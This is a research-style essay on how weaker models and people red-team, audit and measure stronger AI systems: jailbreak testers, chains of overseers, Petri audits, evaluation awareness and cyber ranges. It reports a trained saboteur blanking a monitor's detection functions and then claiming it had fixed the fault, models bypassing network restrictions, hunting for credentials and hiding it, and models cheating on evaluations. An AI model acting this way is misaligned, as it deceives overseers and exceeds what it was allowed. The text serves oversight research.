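Measuring a detection rate directly requires a target with known flaws. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) measured one for ordinary hacking in 400 runs against a single, deliberately vulnerable target. The small model Gemini Flash-Lite broke in completely in 85 per cent of its runs. If a system were thought to have a 50 per cent chance of being vulnerable, a clean report from a tester that reliable would lower the chance to about 13 per cent. But the target software did not adapt to its attacker, and results from one target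 are weak evidence about harder ones.

The study recommends at least 30 runs for each pairing of model and target. Even then, a measured rate of 85 per cent would be uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way. It also recommends recording failures of the AI provider's servers separately from failures of the model. Its first draft confused the two, a mistake that in a safety test could make a dangerous model look safe.

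### Making up for lesser ability

A weaker tester can have other advantages over its target, and special training is probably the most important. The jailbreak study used general models as testers, and Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their trend might not hold for a weak model trained to attack. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports on such models, the best of which succeeded on average 37.8 per cent of the time on goals outside its training, compared with 20.87 per cent for the baseline. On Panfilov and colleagues' median trend, a general model would need to raise its exam score from 0.62 to about 0.74 for a similar gain. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different goals and judges of success.

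*GPT-Red* (2026) describes a much larger effort, in which an attacking model improved by training against defending models. Its attacks became more complex and varied during training, and it had some success against every model it trained against. That does not show how well it would do against a more capable successor to those models. Panfilov and colleagues review earlier work which found that models trained to jailbreak one target often do poorly against newer ones. Developers might therefore have to retrain the attacking model against each new model.

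Developers can also give the tester access an outside attacker would not have. Attacks that use a model's internal calculations generally work better than conversation alone, and they can find strange-looking inputs that people would be unlikely to try. Even seeing the target's reasoning helps. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (Kang, Rawls and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of improving a failed attack. The best explanation of the failure came from the target, in the same session, because it could draw on everything it had seen and on its own reasoning. Removing that reasoning lowered the success of later attacks by 6 to 17 per cent. A separate model was better at writing the next attack than the target was.

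Kang and colleagues' arrangement suits the proposal because it lets a weaker tester use some of the stronger model's ability. However, it relies on the target to explain honestly how it can be defeated. That may be reasonable when developers are looking for jailbreaks in a cooperative model. A deceptive model could give a plausible but wrong explanation, and a weak tester might not be able to tell.

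Giving a weaker model many attempts is cheaper than getting a better model. Earlier studies found that jailbreak success rises predictably with the number of tries. If the tester has a 5 per cent chance of finding an existing flaw on each attempt, 60 independent attempts that find nothing would lower the estimated probability of a flaw from 50 per cent to about 4 per cent. However, repetition doesn't help with flaws the tester can't find. If 70 per cent of possible flaws are beyond it, even unlimited attempts could lower that probability only to about 41 per cent.

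Red-teaming also requires recognising which attacks succeeded. When Panfilov and colleagues changed the judge, the model that scored replies during an attack, the number of behaviours elicited over 25 attempts hardly changed. A better judge was useful mainly for picking the attempt most likely to have worked. Developers can therefore let a cheap model generate attacks and check all the results later. This works if the checker can recognise harm, as it usually can in an answer to a plainly forbidden question. It is less likely to recognise a subtle fault in code written by a more capable model.

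A tester doesn't have to invent every attack. Some strategies that people discovered, such as spreading a request over several turns, work on many models. Developers could also replay the opening of a recorded conversation and let the new model continue it, which would give a weak tester a realistic situation it might not have thought of. But recordings from older models may not include the situations in which a more capable model would first become dangerous.

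### Chains of overseers

If a small capability gap only slightly reduces a tester's effectiveness, developers might cover a large gap in several small steps. A trusted model would check a slightly more capable one, which would then check the next. This resembles Omohundro's plan for a series of provably safe systems, except that each step depends on a model's judgement instead of a proof. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) estimated how often such chains would work.

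They measured ability with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. A player with rating G beats a player with rating H with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Players with equal ratings each win half the time. A player 100 points behind wins about 36 per cent of the time, and one 400 points behind wins about 9 per cent. Engels and colleagues measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. They also rated each model's skill separately as an overseer and as an opponent in four games.

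In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden enemy among the players. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question and a third decides who is right. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a fault in a program so that it still passes its tests, and another inspects the code. Wargames is a role-play in which a fictional AI tries to escape from its company while a monitor tries to stop it.

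| Game | Chain's success at a 400-point gap | Who gains more from general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% | overseer |
| Mafia | 13.5% | overseer |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | opponent |
| Wargames | 9.4% | overseer |

The 400 points are the difference in general ability between the first overseer and the last system it is meant to control. Every step has to succeed, so the chain's probability of success is the product of the probabilities of success at each step. The percentages in the table are for the best number of steps in each game.

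Suppose a game is even between equally able players, and each point of general ability adds a point of skill in the game. Overseeing an opponent 400 points ahead in a single step then succeeds about 9 per cent of the time. Adding a model halfway between them splits the oversight into two steps that each succeed 24 per cent of the time. Both steps succeed only about 6 per cent of the time, so the chain is less reliable than the single step.

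Now suppose the game favours overseers by 400 points, so that an overseer beats an equally able opponent 91 per cent of the time. Direct oversight across the same gap then succeeds half the time. Splitting the gap into two steps raises the overall success rate to 58 per cent, since each step succeeds 76 per cent of the time, but using three steps lowers it to 56 per cent. So a chain can help when oversight is easier than evasion, but not when it is harder. Engels and colleagues found the same pattern in a wider range of cases.

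Debate's success rate of 51.7 per cent is barely better than chance, since a judge who picked sides at random would be right half the time. The rate is much higher than in the other three games, but players who act at random almost never win those.

Experiments with people also suggest that judging a more knowledgeable model is hard. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 participants difficult questions that an older GPT-4 model answered correctly 75 per cent of the time. All could discuss the questions with the model, and half first read its arguments for both possible answers. Reading both sides helped when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching online, even when the answers were wrong.

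Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier experiment with more encouraging results, in which people working with a model outperformed both the model alone and people alone. Much of the benefit probably came from people knowing things the model did not, so they could answer the questions they knew and trust the model on the rest. This advantage will shrink as models learn more, and a model's predecessor may never have had it.

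The chain figures are very uncertain. Engels and colleagues tested models whose general ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, a spread of only 274 points, so every result for a 400-point gap is an extrapolation. The strongest model was an early 2025 version of GPT-4o. The models were also told to deceive, and deception under instruction may differ from deception learned in training. The calculation treats the steps as independent, although related models may make the same mistakes.

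The result for Backdoor Code may be too pessimistic. More capable opponents won more often mainly because they wrote more working backdoors, and those backdoors were no harder to detect. Once a model can reliably write a working backdoor, further ability might help it little, at least in programs this short. But real attacks can span many files, where a backdoor is presumably easier to hide.

If a single failure meant permanent loss of control, even a chain that succeeded in 99 per cent of uses would have only about a 50 per cent chance of avoiding that loss over 69 uses.

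Engels and colleagues recommend choosing forms of oversight where the overseer starts with an advantage and benefits more from extra ability than the opponent does. They use a simple game of counting to 21 to illustrate how an advantage can run out. Models improved until they found the game's perfect strategy, after which greater intelligence made no difference. Proof checking favours the defender even more. Neither jailbreak testing nor the search for backdoors has a known point at which extra ability stops helping the stronger side.

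## Auditing a new model with its predecessor

An alignment audit, unlike a jailbreak test, looks for unwanted behaviour that nobody asked for, such as deceiving a user or switching off a monitor. Auditors can't know in advance which kinds a new model will show, so they put it in many situations and examine what it does. People can't stage enough situations by hand, and Anthropic has usually given much of the work to the new model's predecessor.

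### How an automated audit works

In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that automates most of an audit. A researcher starts by writing a seed instruction, a plain-language description of a situation to test. For example, the researcher might use a seed to check whether a coding assistant, told to repair a safety monitor that keeps crashing, would disable it instead.

An auditor model builds a simulated world from the seed. It invents a company, writes the target's standing instructions and plays the user. It also simulates the target's tools, so if the target tries to open the monitor's code, the auditor generates a plausible file. The auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else, or write part of the target's side and let the target continue. A judge model then scores each transcript on scales such as deception and self-preservation,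 and people read the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

Anthropic's first published trial ran 111 seeds on 14 models. Some models that found wrongdoing in a fictional company's files tried to report it to outsiders, sometimes even when the "wrongdoing" was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suspects that the models were following a familiar kind of story more than trying to prevent harm. A score alone would not reveal this, which is why reading the transcripts matters.

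Researchers can measure how much an auditor misses by planting a known behaviour in a model and checking whether the auditor finds it. Anthropic did this in 2025 with several auditing agents. The one built for broad searches found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but it also produced many suspicious transcripts that a person had to review. Another agent had to discover a goal that a model had been trained to keep secret. It succeeded in 13 per cent of runs, and often failed because it fixated on an early idea. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42 per cent.

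These rates can go into the earlier formula for the value of a clean report. If developers think there is a 50 per cent chance of a problem, a clean report from an auditor that finds 70 per cent of problems lowers that chance to about 23 per cent. If the auditor finds 42 per cent of problems, the chance falls only to about 37 per cent. Planted behaviours may be easier or harder to find than those that arise in ordinary training.

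### Who audits whom at Anthropic

Until 2026, the auditor was always a variant of one of Anthropic's previous frontier models, with weaker safeguards so that it would play a malicious user. Using a different model also reduced the risk that a model would judge its own behaviour too leniently. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company changed this practice because Mythos Preview was a far more effective auditor than earlier models. It drew out more concerning behaviour in more realistic scenarios. This fits the jailbreak results, in which testers did worse as the target's lead in ability grew.

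Anthropic therefore ran the audit twice, once with the predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, as auditor and judge, and once with Mythos Preview auditing and judging itself. Each model worked through about 1,150 scenarios, for about 2,300 sessions in total, and a single session could contain dozens of conversations. Some sessions used real tools on isolated computers, with copies of Anthropic's code.

The company then looked for signs that Mythos Preview had favoured itself. The choice of auditor changed specific findings but not the overall comparison between models. No measure showed Mythos Preview as significantly worse than an earlier model under one auditor and significantly better under the other.

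That makes gross favouritism less likely, but a milder bias could turn "significantly worse" into "no clear difference" without producing opposite verdicts. The auditors could also agree because they share a blind spot, which is quite possible since the same company trained both. In a separate comparison, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 audit an early version of Mythos Preview using the public version of Petri, and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored the results. The early version was at or near the top on the safety measures.

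The change of auditor is a mixed result for the proposal. The new model is a more skilled auditor than its predecessor but less independent, because it would share any hidden goal with its target. Running both is sensible, but it also means the predecessor was no longer good enough alone.

Opus 4.6 was more useful for reviewing what its successor had already done, because this did not require it to invent a convincing situation. Anthropic used it to summarise several hundred thousand transcripts from Mythos Preview's training and rate how concerning each was. The review found that Mythos Preview occasionally got round network restrictions to download data that made its task easier. It tried this in about 0.05 per cent of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01 per cent. People reading transcripts at random would have been unlikely to find such rare cases.

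Anthropic ran alignment tests on an early version of Mythos Preview, including a large automated audit, during a 24-hour hold before wide use inside the company. The tests found no sign of a coherent harmful goal, and Anthropic then allowed wide internal use. The most concerning behaviour appeared only later, while staff were using the model under monitoring. For example, early versions searched computers' memory for credentials that Anthropic had chosen not to give them, and in rare cases hid what they had done. Anthropic believes these versions were taking reckless shortcuts on assigned tasks, and it saw no cases this severe in the final version.

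The audit had missed this behaviour partly because very long working sessions are hard to fake and partly because it was rare. Attempts to hide rule-breaking appeared in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions, so a random sample of 2,300 would have at most about a 2 per cent chance of including one. Auditors can improve those odds by creating situations that tempt the model to misbehave, but they need to know which situations would do so. Anthropic has since added scenarios that continue real sessions in which its models behaved badly. These help to check for known problems, but a new model might misbehave in other situations.

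### An audit of three saboteurs

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's audit on models they knew to be dangerous. They started with a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had knowledge of Anthropic's internal systems, and trained three variants of it to sabotage the company's work. The training examples came from a model instructed to sabotage subtly for two of the variants, and to do as much damage as possible for the third. The researchers removed the instructions and the model's reasoning from the examples before training, so that the variants learned only the behaviour. They used two harmless models for comparison.

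Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide from the audit results which of the five models were saboteurs, without knowing how many there were of each kind. One transcript closely matched the example of the crashing monitor. The saboteur made the monitor's detection functions return empty results, then reported that it had fixed the fault.

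Bowman classified all five models correctly. He put the chance that a model was a saboteur above 97 per cent for each actual saboteur and below 50 per cent for each harmless model. The automated auditor's summary and average scores exposed only the variant trained to do as much damage as possible.

The judge had detected the sabotage by the other two in almost every transcript that contained it, but the evidence disappeared when the system combined the scores from thousands of transcripts. Suppose 20 of 2,100 transcripts score 10 out of 10 for sabotage and the rest average 2. The overall average is 2.08, barely different from a harmless model's. Bowman caught the two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the highest scores, including the highest scores for bizarre behaviour.

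This failure looks fairly easy to reduce, since a system could always report its worst transcripts alongside the average. The task was also unusually hard because the comparison models behaved worse than Anthropic's released models. The scores alone would have been enough to identify all three saboteurs if they had been compared with the released Sonnet 4.5.

A saboteur that hides is harder to catch. Treutlein and colleagues had not trained their three saboteurs to conceal their behaviour from an audit, and all three sometimes did things that no honest mistake could explain. A more careful saboteur might only do slightly worse work than it could. No single transcript would then be clear evidence of sabotage, so auditors would have to compare its average performance over many tasks, which current auditing agents do not do well.

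Another transcript shows how much the auditors relied on reading the models' reasoning. A simulated manager pressed one saboteur to release an AI model without permission, and the saboteur correctly refused. But in its reasoning, it mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic and noted that, if this was a test, refusing might earn it more freedom for sabotage later. An auditor who saw only the refusal would have counted it as good behaviour.

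Tests by outside researchers suggest that this kind of evidence may not always be available. The researchers placed an early version of Mythos Preview partway through tasks in which it appeared to have already begun undermining safety research. It continued in 12 per cent of cases, compared with 7 per cent for a later version and 3 per cent for Opus 4.6. When the models did continue, Mythos Preview's output conflicted with its reasoning in 65 per cent of cases, and Opus 4.6's in 5 per cent. The set-up was artificial, and Mythos Preview never began such sabotage unprompted in these tests. But an audit's success at catching overt saboteurs is rather weak evidence that it would catch a model whose output conflicts with its reasoning.

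### Dividing the work between people and AI

Bowman depended on the AI judge even while correcting its summary. At five minutes each, all 2,100 transcripts would take 175 hours to read, and a person with two hours could read only 24. A reviewer in this position can catch what the summary leaves out, but is unlikely to see a transcript that the judge scored as harmless.

People may also rely too heavily on AI assessments. Park, Barreto and colleagues had 71 people test AI shopping assistants with and without AI help in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026). One agent suggested attacks, another flagged possible failures and a third drafted reports. With this help, the average attack success rate rose from 4.0 to 14.2 per cent, and individual testers tried a wider range of attacks. But the suggestions sometimes narrowed what people tried next, and testers often accepted the AI's assessments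 and draft reports with little change.

Shopping assistants are much easier to judge than a capable model that may be hiding a goal, so overreliance could be worse in an alignment audit. If Bowman had accepted the automated summary in the same way, he would have missed two of the three saboteurs. His success therefore supports having an expert read the original transcripts more strongly than it supports human approval alone.

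Four responsible-AI professionals told Park and colleagues that they needed more than a list of failures. They wanted to know what an audit had covered and whether a successful attack would still work after a repair. They also wanted to test the auditing agents themselves, which a developer can do by planting saboteurs.

### Models that recognise a test

An audit can mislead even if the auditor and the judge do their jobs perfectly, because the target may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better than it otherwise would. Suppose a dangerous model would misbehave in 23 of 2,300 sessions if it believed they were all real, but it recognises 29 per cent of the sessions as tests and behaves well in those. About 16 cases remain for the auditor to find if the recognised sessions are a random selection, but none remain if they include every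 session with an opportunity for serious harm.

Developers used to measure a model's suspicion that it was being tested mainly by counting how often it mentioned this, which misses unstated suspicion. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also used a white-box method, which examines a model's internal calculations. A tool called an activation verbaliser translated patterns in those calculations into short descriptions. In one scenario, a fictional company told the model to slip paid product recommendations into cooking advice. The model's replies showed no suspicion, but the descriptions referred to an evaluation of its authenticity.

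Anthropic found signs of unspoken awareness of being tested in about 29 per cent of transcripts, counting each conversation within a session separately. The share depends a lot on the unit counted. Only 7.6 per cent of the model's turns showed awareness, spoken or unspoken, and another 9.4 per cent were ambiguous. More than half of full sessions showed awareness, although a few of these ended with an open discussion of the test. In a sample of about 2,700 turns from real coding work at Anthropic, the rate was roughly 0.3 per cent.

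Anthropic considers 29 per cent low enough that it still understands the model reasonably well. But awareness was especially common in scenarios about being shut down, having great freedom in high-stakes work or discovering something dangerous. These are among the situations an alignment audit most needs to test. The company saw no obvious differences in how well the model behaved in those scenarios. The measurement is also uncertain, because a second white-box method agreed with it only weakly.

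For a more direct check, the researchers weakened the internal patterns associated with being tested and repeated the audit. In an early version of Mythos Preview, this moderately increased bad behaviour, mostly cooperation with people's harmful requests. It had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation, and the model still behaved better than Opus 4.6 did normally. This is probably the best evidence that the model's awareness of being tested was not hiding much worse behaviour. However, the researchers could weaken the patterns only slightly before the model's output began to break down, so some awareness may have remained.

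### Making tests more realistic

A model can recognize a test from clues in the environment, such as a user who behaves implausibly or a tool that gives inconsistent results. The task can also give the test away, for example if it offers the model a chance to prevent its own shutdown, which rarely happens in ordinary work. An auditor can remove the clues in the environment, but removing those in the task may also remove the temptation that the test is meant to offer.

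Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes two changes aimed mainly at making the test environment more realistic. A separate model checks each of the auditor's actions and sends it back for rewriting if it looks unrealistic, and researchers rewrote many seeds with more concrete detail. With both changes, the rate at which Claude models mentioned being tested fell by a median of 47.3 per cent. Nobody yet knew how much unspoken awareness had fallen. Some models also took fewer unrequested actions, apparently because they missed opportunities that were now well hidden among ordinary material. A more realistic test can therefore produce better results even if the model is no safer.

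Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured realism by comparison. They gave a judge model an audit transcript and a transcript of real use, and asked which one was the test. After repeating this with many real transcripts, they calculated

realism win rate = pairs in which the judge took the audit for the real transcript / all pairs.

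With 25 real transcripts, an audit that fools the judge 8 times has a realism win rate of 32 per cent. A judge that could not tell audits from real use would be wrong about half the time, so the goal is roughly 50 per cent.

The experiment used five coding scenarios in which the target was told to fix a program that could never pass its tests, without changing the tests. Sonnet 4.5 was auditor, target and judge. When the auditor had to invent everything, the average win rate was 4.6 per cent. Giving it real system prompts, tool definitions and program code raised this to 32.8 per cent. The target cheated about as often with the real materials as without them, so the less realistic tests had not been noticeably misleading about this kind of cheating by this model.

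Realistic materials helped much less in a scenario where the target could prevent its own shutdown. The win rate stayed near zero with real resources alone, reached 15.0 per cent after the researchers rewrote the scenario, and rose only to 19.3 per cent with both. Part of the difficulty lies with the judge, which also tended to mistake real conversations involving harmful requests for tests. If models suspect that any high-stakes situation is a test, they would suspect even a perfect simulation.

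In ordinary coding scenarios, the more capable Claude Opus 4.5 produced more realistic audits than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Judges also differed greatly in how well they spotted tests. A predecessor may therefore build less convincing tests for a successor that is better at recognizing them as tests. Giving the auditor real materials partly offsets this, since it does not have to invent them.

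### The models since Mythos Preview

Automated audits have remained part of Anthropic's releases. In June 2026, the company reported that Claude Mythos 5 showed a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment in Mythos Preview as very low. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from 1 September, raised the rating for catastrophic harm to low, which the company attributed to greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. As with the early versions of Mythos Preview, these events revealed something about the models that the alignment audit had not. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at low three weeks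 later. The rating was still low for Mythos 5.2 in November, and the blogger thezvi tentatively agreed with it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted version, Fable 5.2, flagged interactions as possible tests more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used outside credentials or files in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5. Better training or better recognition of tests could explain the fall. Opus 5.5 did almost as well, at 3.3 per cent, but flagged possible tests less often, which suggests that recognition is not the whole explanation.

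Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше*, a Macedonian news report on the release, adds that Mythos 5.2 was better than earlier Claude models at acting covertly in several tests, especially when overseers could not see its reasoning. Anthropic nevertheless considers the model's performance on new tests of covert action low enough for overseers to detect harmful behaviour when the stakes are high.

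## Measuring what a general system can do to a network

An alignment audit examines how a model tends to behave, but developers also need to know how much damage the model could do to a computer network if it tried, or if a customer told it to. To measure this, they build a target and instruct the model to attack it. Weak tools are more useful here than in jailbreak testing or auditing, because a very simple program can often check whether a far more capable attacker has succeeded.

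### From puzzles to simulated networks

The simplest tests are capture-the-flag challenges. The evaluator hides a short piece of text, the flag, where the model should not be able to reach it, and the model has to retrieve it. In the earlier image library example, the evaluator could write a small decoder without the size check, put the flag in a protected file on the same machine and ask the model for the file's contents. A program then compares the model's answer with the flag.

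The UK's AISI has 95 such narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of them a year later. The tasks are cheap and easy to compare, but each tests one skill in isolation and reveals from the start that there is a flaw to find. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) adds that they are unrealistic, fairly simple and a poor imitation of a monitored network.

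Harder tests, such as CyberGym and ExploitBench, use known vulnerabilities in real software. The evaluator installs an old version of the image library, with a flaw that its maintainers have since repaired, and asks the model to trigger or exploit it. Real code is much larger and messier than a puzzle, but grading is still easy because a working attack should succeed on the old version and fail on the repaired one. However, the flaws are public, so the model may remember them from its training data. OpenAI was worried about this when GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, so it built an internal version of the benchmark labelled June–August 2026. A perfect score also can't distinguish a model from a better one.

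In a cyber range, the model attacks a whole network and has to plan and combine many steps. The image library might run on a public web server, and exploiting it would be only the first step towards reaching a database on another part of the network. Ranges come closest to a real attack, but they take far more work to build, and a range that leaves out the defenders can still be misleadingly easy.

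### The Last Ones

AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from initial reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 runs. It averaged 22 steps per run, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later completed the attack in 2 of 10 runs.

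A newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 in May, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *AI Safety News*, which gives the figure second-hand. The Decoder reported that this version also solved "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had never solved Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office computers that came before the industrial equipment, so its failure is very little evidence of how well it could attack that equipment.

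The Last Ones had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access.

### A harder network with no planted route

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a much harder range that simulates a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the US security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the range's protections, including signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated machine for administrators and automated protection on individual computers.

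GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 completed runs, and that an unrelated fault cut a twelfth short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had spent five months on the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

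Zero Energy's designers only had to set a goal and check whether the model had reached it, without planting a route for it to find. The models worked out their own route by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building or repairing tools. In a range like The Last Ones, the designers have to think of every step themselves, so they mainly test for attacks they already understand. Zero Energy is important for the proposal because people and weak tools can use its design to measure an attacker more skilled than they are.

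They also need to know how secure the range is. Zero Energy's router was misconfigured, which let the models start further inside the network than AISI had intended, and nobody corrected this before the test, despite help from SpecterOps and the NCSC. The range also had no security team to respond to an attack, a standard Windows protection was turned off, and the software lacked recent patches. It was small, with no cloud services and no real users.

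The NCSC's Peter Haigh warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports him saying that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

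The missing security team is probably the most important of these conditions. The testing company Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of single challenges. Astra's average success rate was higher in simulated network attacks (100 per cent against 94) and in finding and exploiting flaws (100 per cent against 85), but almost the same in evasion (52 per cent against 51). Astra was apparently better at breaking in but no better at going unnoticed, and a range without defenders measures only the ability to break in. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that future tests include active defenders.

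### What ten runs can show

Evaluators often run a range only about ten times, which leaves a lot of uncertainty. Suppose a model fails all ten runs. If its true success rate is p, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰, assuming that the runs are independent. This chance falls to 5 per cent when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26.

If a model fails all ten test runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A model that succeeded in 10 per cent of attempts would fail all ten runs about 35 per cent of the time. Someone who used that model once on each of 50 similar networks could expect to break into five.

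When a model does succeed, a similar calculation gives a minimum for its true success rate. The last column of the table shows this minimum, which is the rate at which a model would have only a 5 per cent chance of doing at least as well as it did.

| Model and range | Runs solved | Lowest compatible success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, The Last Ones | 2 of 10 | 4% |
| Mythos Preview (April), The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 9% |
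| Mythos Preview (May), The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 30% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 76% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 78% |

Small differences between models mean little with so few runs. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and solved 9 of their 20 runs between them, the newer one would still solve at least three more than the older one about 18 per cent of the time. The success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. On Zero Energy, two models always succeeded and one never did, a difference much too large to be explained by chance unless GPT-5.6 Sol had very few attempts.

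Showing that a model rarely succeeds takes many runs. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time, an evaluator needs 299 failures in a row, which would cost about $50,000 at $168 a run. Showing that it succeeds less than one time in a thousand takes 2,995 failures in a row.

### From scores to release decisions

Even 2,995 failures would be evidence only about the model as the evaluators ran it. AISI limited each run of The Last Ones to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit. A better scaffold or a skilled human partner might also have taken it further. A model could also fail on purpose to appear less dangerous. For these reasons, the tests establish only a minimum for what a model can do. AISI thinks the Astra models can probably do more than they did in Zero Energy.

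The minimum also holds only in conditions like those of the test, so finishing an undefended range does not establish a minimum success rate against a defended one. A high score can overstate ability if the model takes a shortcut. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Leftovers from an earlier test can also inflate a score. RAND saw one model save time and money by building on a different model's progress on the same target. Evaluators should therefore rebuild the target before every run and check how the model obtained the flag.

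Developers usually act on such results by setting thresholds in advance and attaching safeguards to each. OpenAI's highest level for cyber risk, Critical, covers a model that can invent and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at that level in September 2026, after an assessment that combined public and private benchmarks with expert judgement. The public versions have guardrails against cyberattacks, but AISI tested the model without them.

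Irregular's assessment of GPT-6 Astra found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. A company that took this failure as a limit on Astra's ability might have settled for weaker safeguards. Three months later, AISI reported that the same model had solved Zero Energy, which was partly hardened. A rule that requires safeguards after a success is therefore much safer than one that waives them after a failure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly says of its alignment tests that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

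### Where AI helps the evaluator

AI can do much of the evaluator's work, including building new tasks to replace those that have become too easy or leaked into training data. To turn a past vulnerability into a task, an AI can read the public description, set up the old software and write the instructions. A mechanical check then confirms that the flaw is present in the old version and gone from the repaired one.

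Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, instead used AI to build tasks from past incidents in which models taking a security test attacked real organisations that were not part of it. They had a model write 100 detailed scenarios likely to bring out the same behaviour.

An AI can also simulate the network used in a test, so that no real systems are within reach. Souly and colleagues did this with a version of the auditing tool Petri, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 usually simulated the network. Opus 5 made mistakes, and GPT-6 Astra detected some of them. The researchers therefore gave Opus 5 simple programs for tasks it got wrong, such as calculating a file's digital fingerprint, and more chances to go back and correct errors. Again, a tool that is narrow by function was more dependable than a general model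 at an exact task.

In other tests, AI both attacks and defends. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) describes a cyber range of 37 machines in which an AI defender has to protect the network against an automated attacker for two hours, about as long as the attacker needs to reach its goals when nobody resists. The defender has to limit the disruption from its own measures as well as the damage from the attack, so it can't do well just by disconnecting every machine. *BlueSTAR* (2026) tests another AI defender on two ranges that include industrial equipment, a power distribution process in one and a water tank in the other.

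A program can easily check whether a model has produced a flag, but it is harder for a program to judge whether an action was within the rules of the test. Souly and colleagues used language models as judges for this. They repeatedly revised the judges' instructions and had people check the results, but they report no error rate, so it is hard to tell how reliable the grades would be without human checking.

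Somebody also has to check what the models did. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which would take one person about 11,750 hours at five minutes each. Anthropic found the incidents, which involved only six runs, by the second day, presumably with a good deal of automation. A scanner that caught all six but wrongly flagged one harmless run in a thousand would raise about 141 false alarms, and only 4 per cent of its alarms would be real.

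A scanner may also miss relevant behaviour when a new model behaves differently from older ones. Souly and colleagues' tools sometimes missed places where GPT-6 Astra had identified its environment as simulated, because its reasoning differed so much from that of earlier models. The researchers measured this better by checking each message separately instead of the whole transcript at once. They do not give a rate for these misses either. AISI has since released Transect, a tool that helps people follow an agent's work, decide what to look at closely and check their interpretation against the transcript.

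### Attacks that nobody asked for

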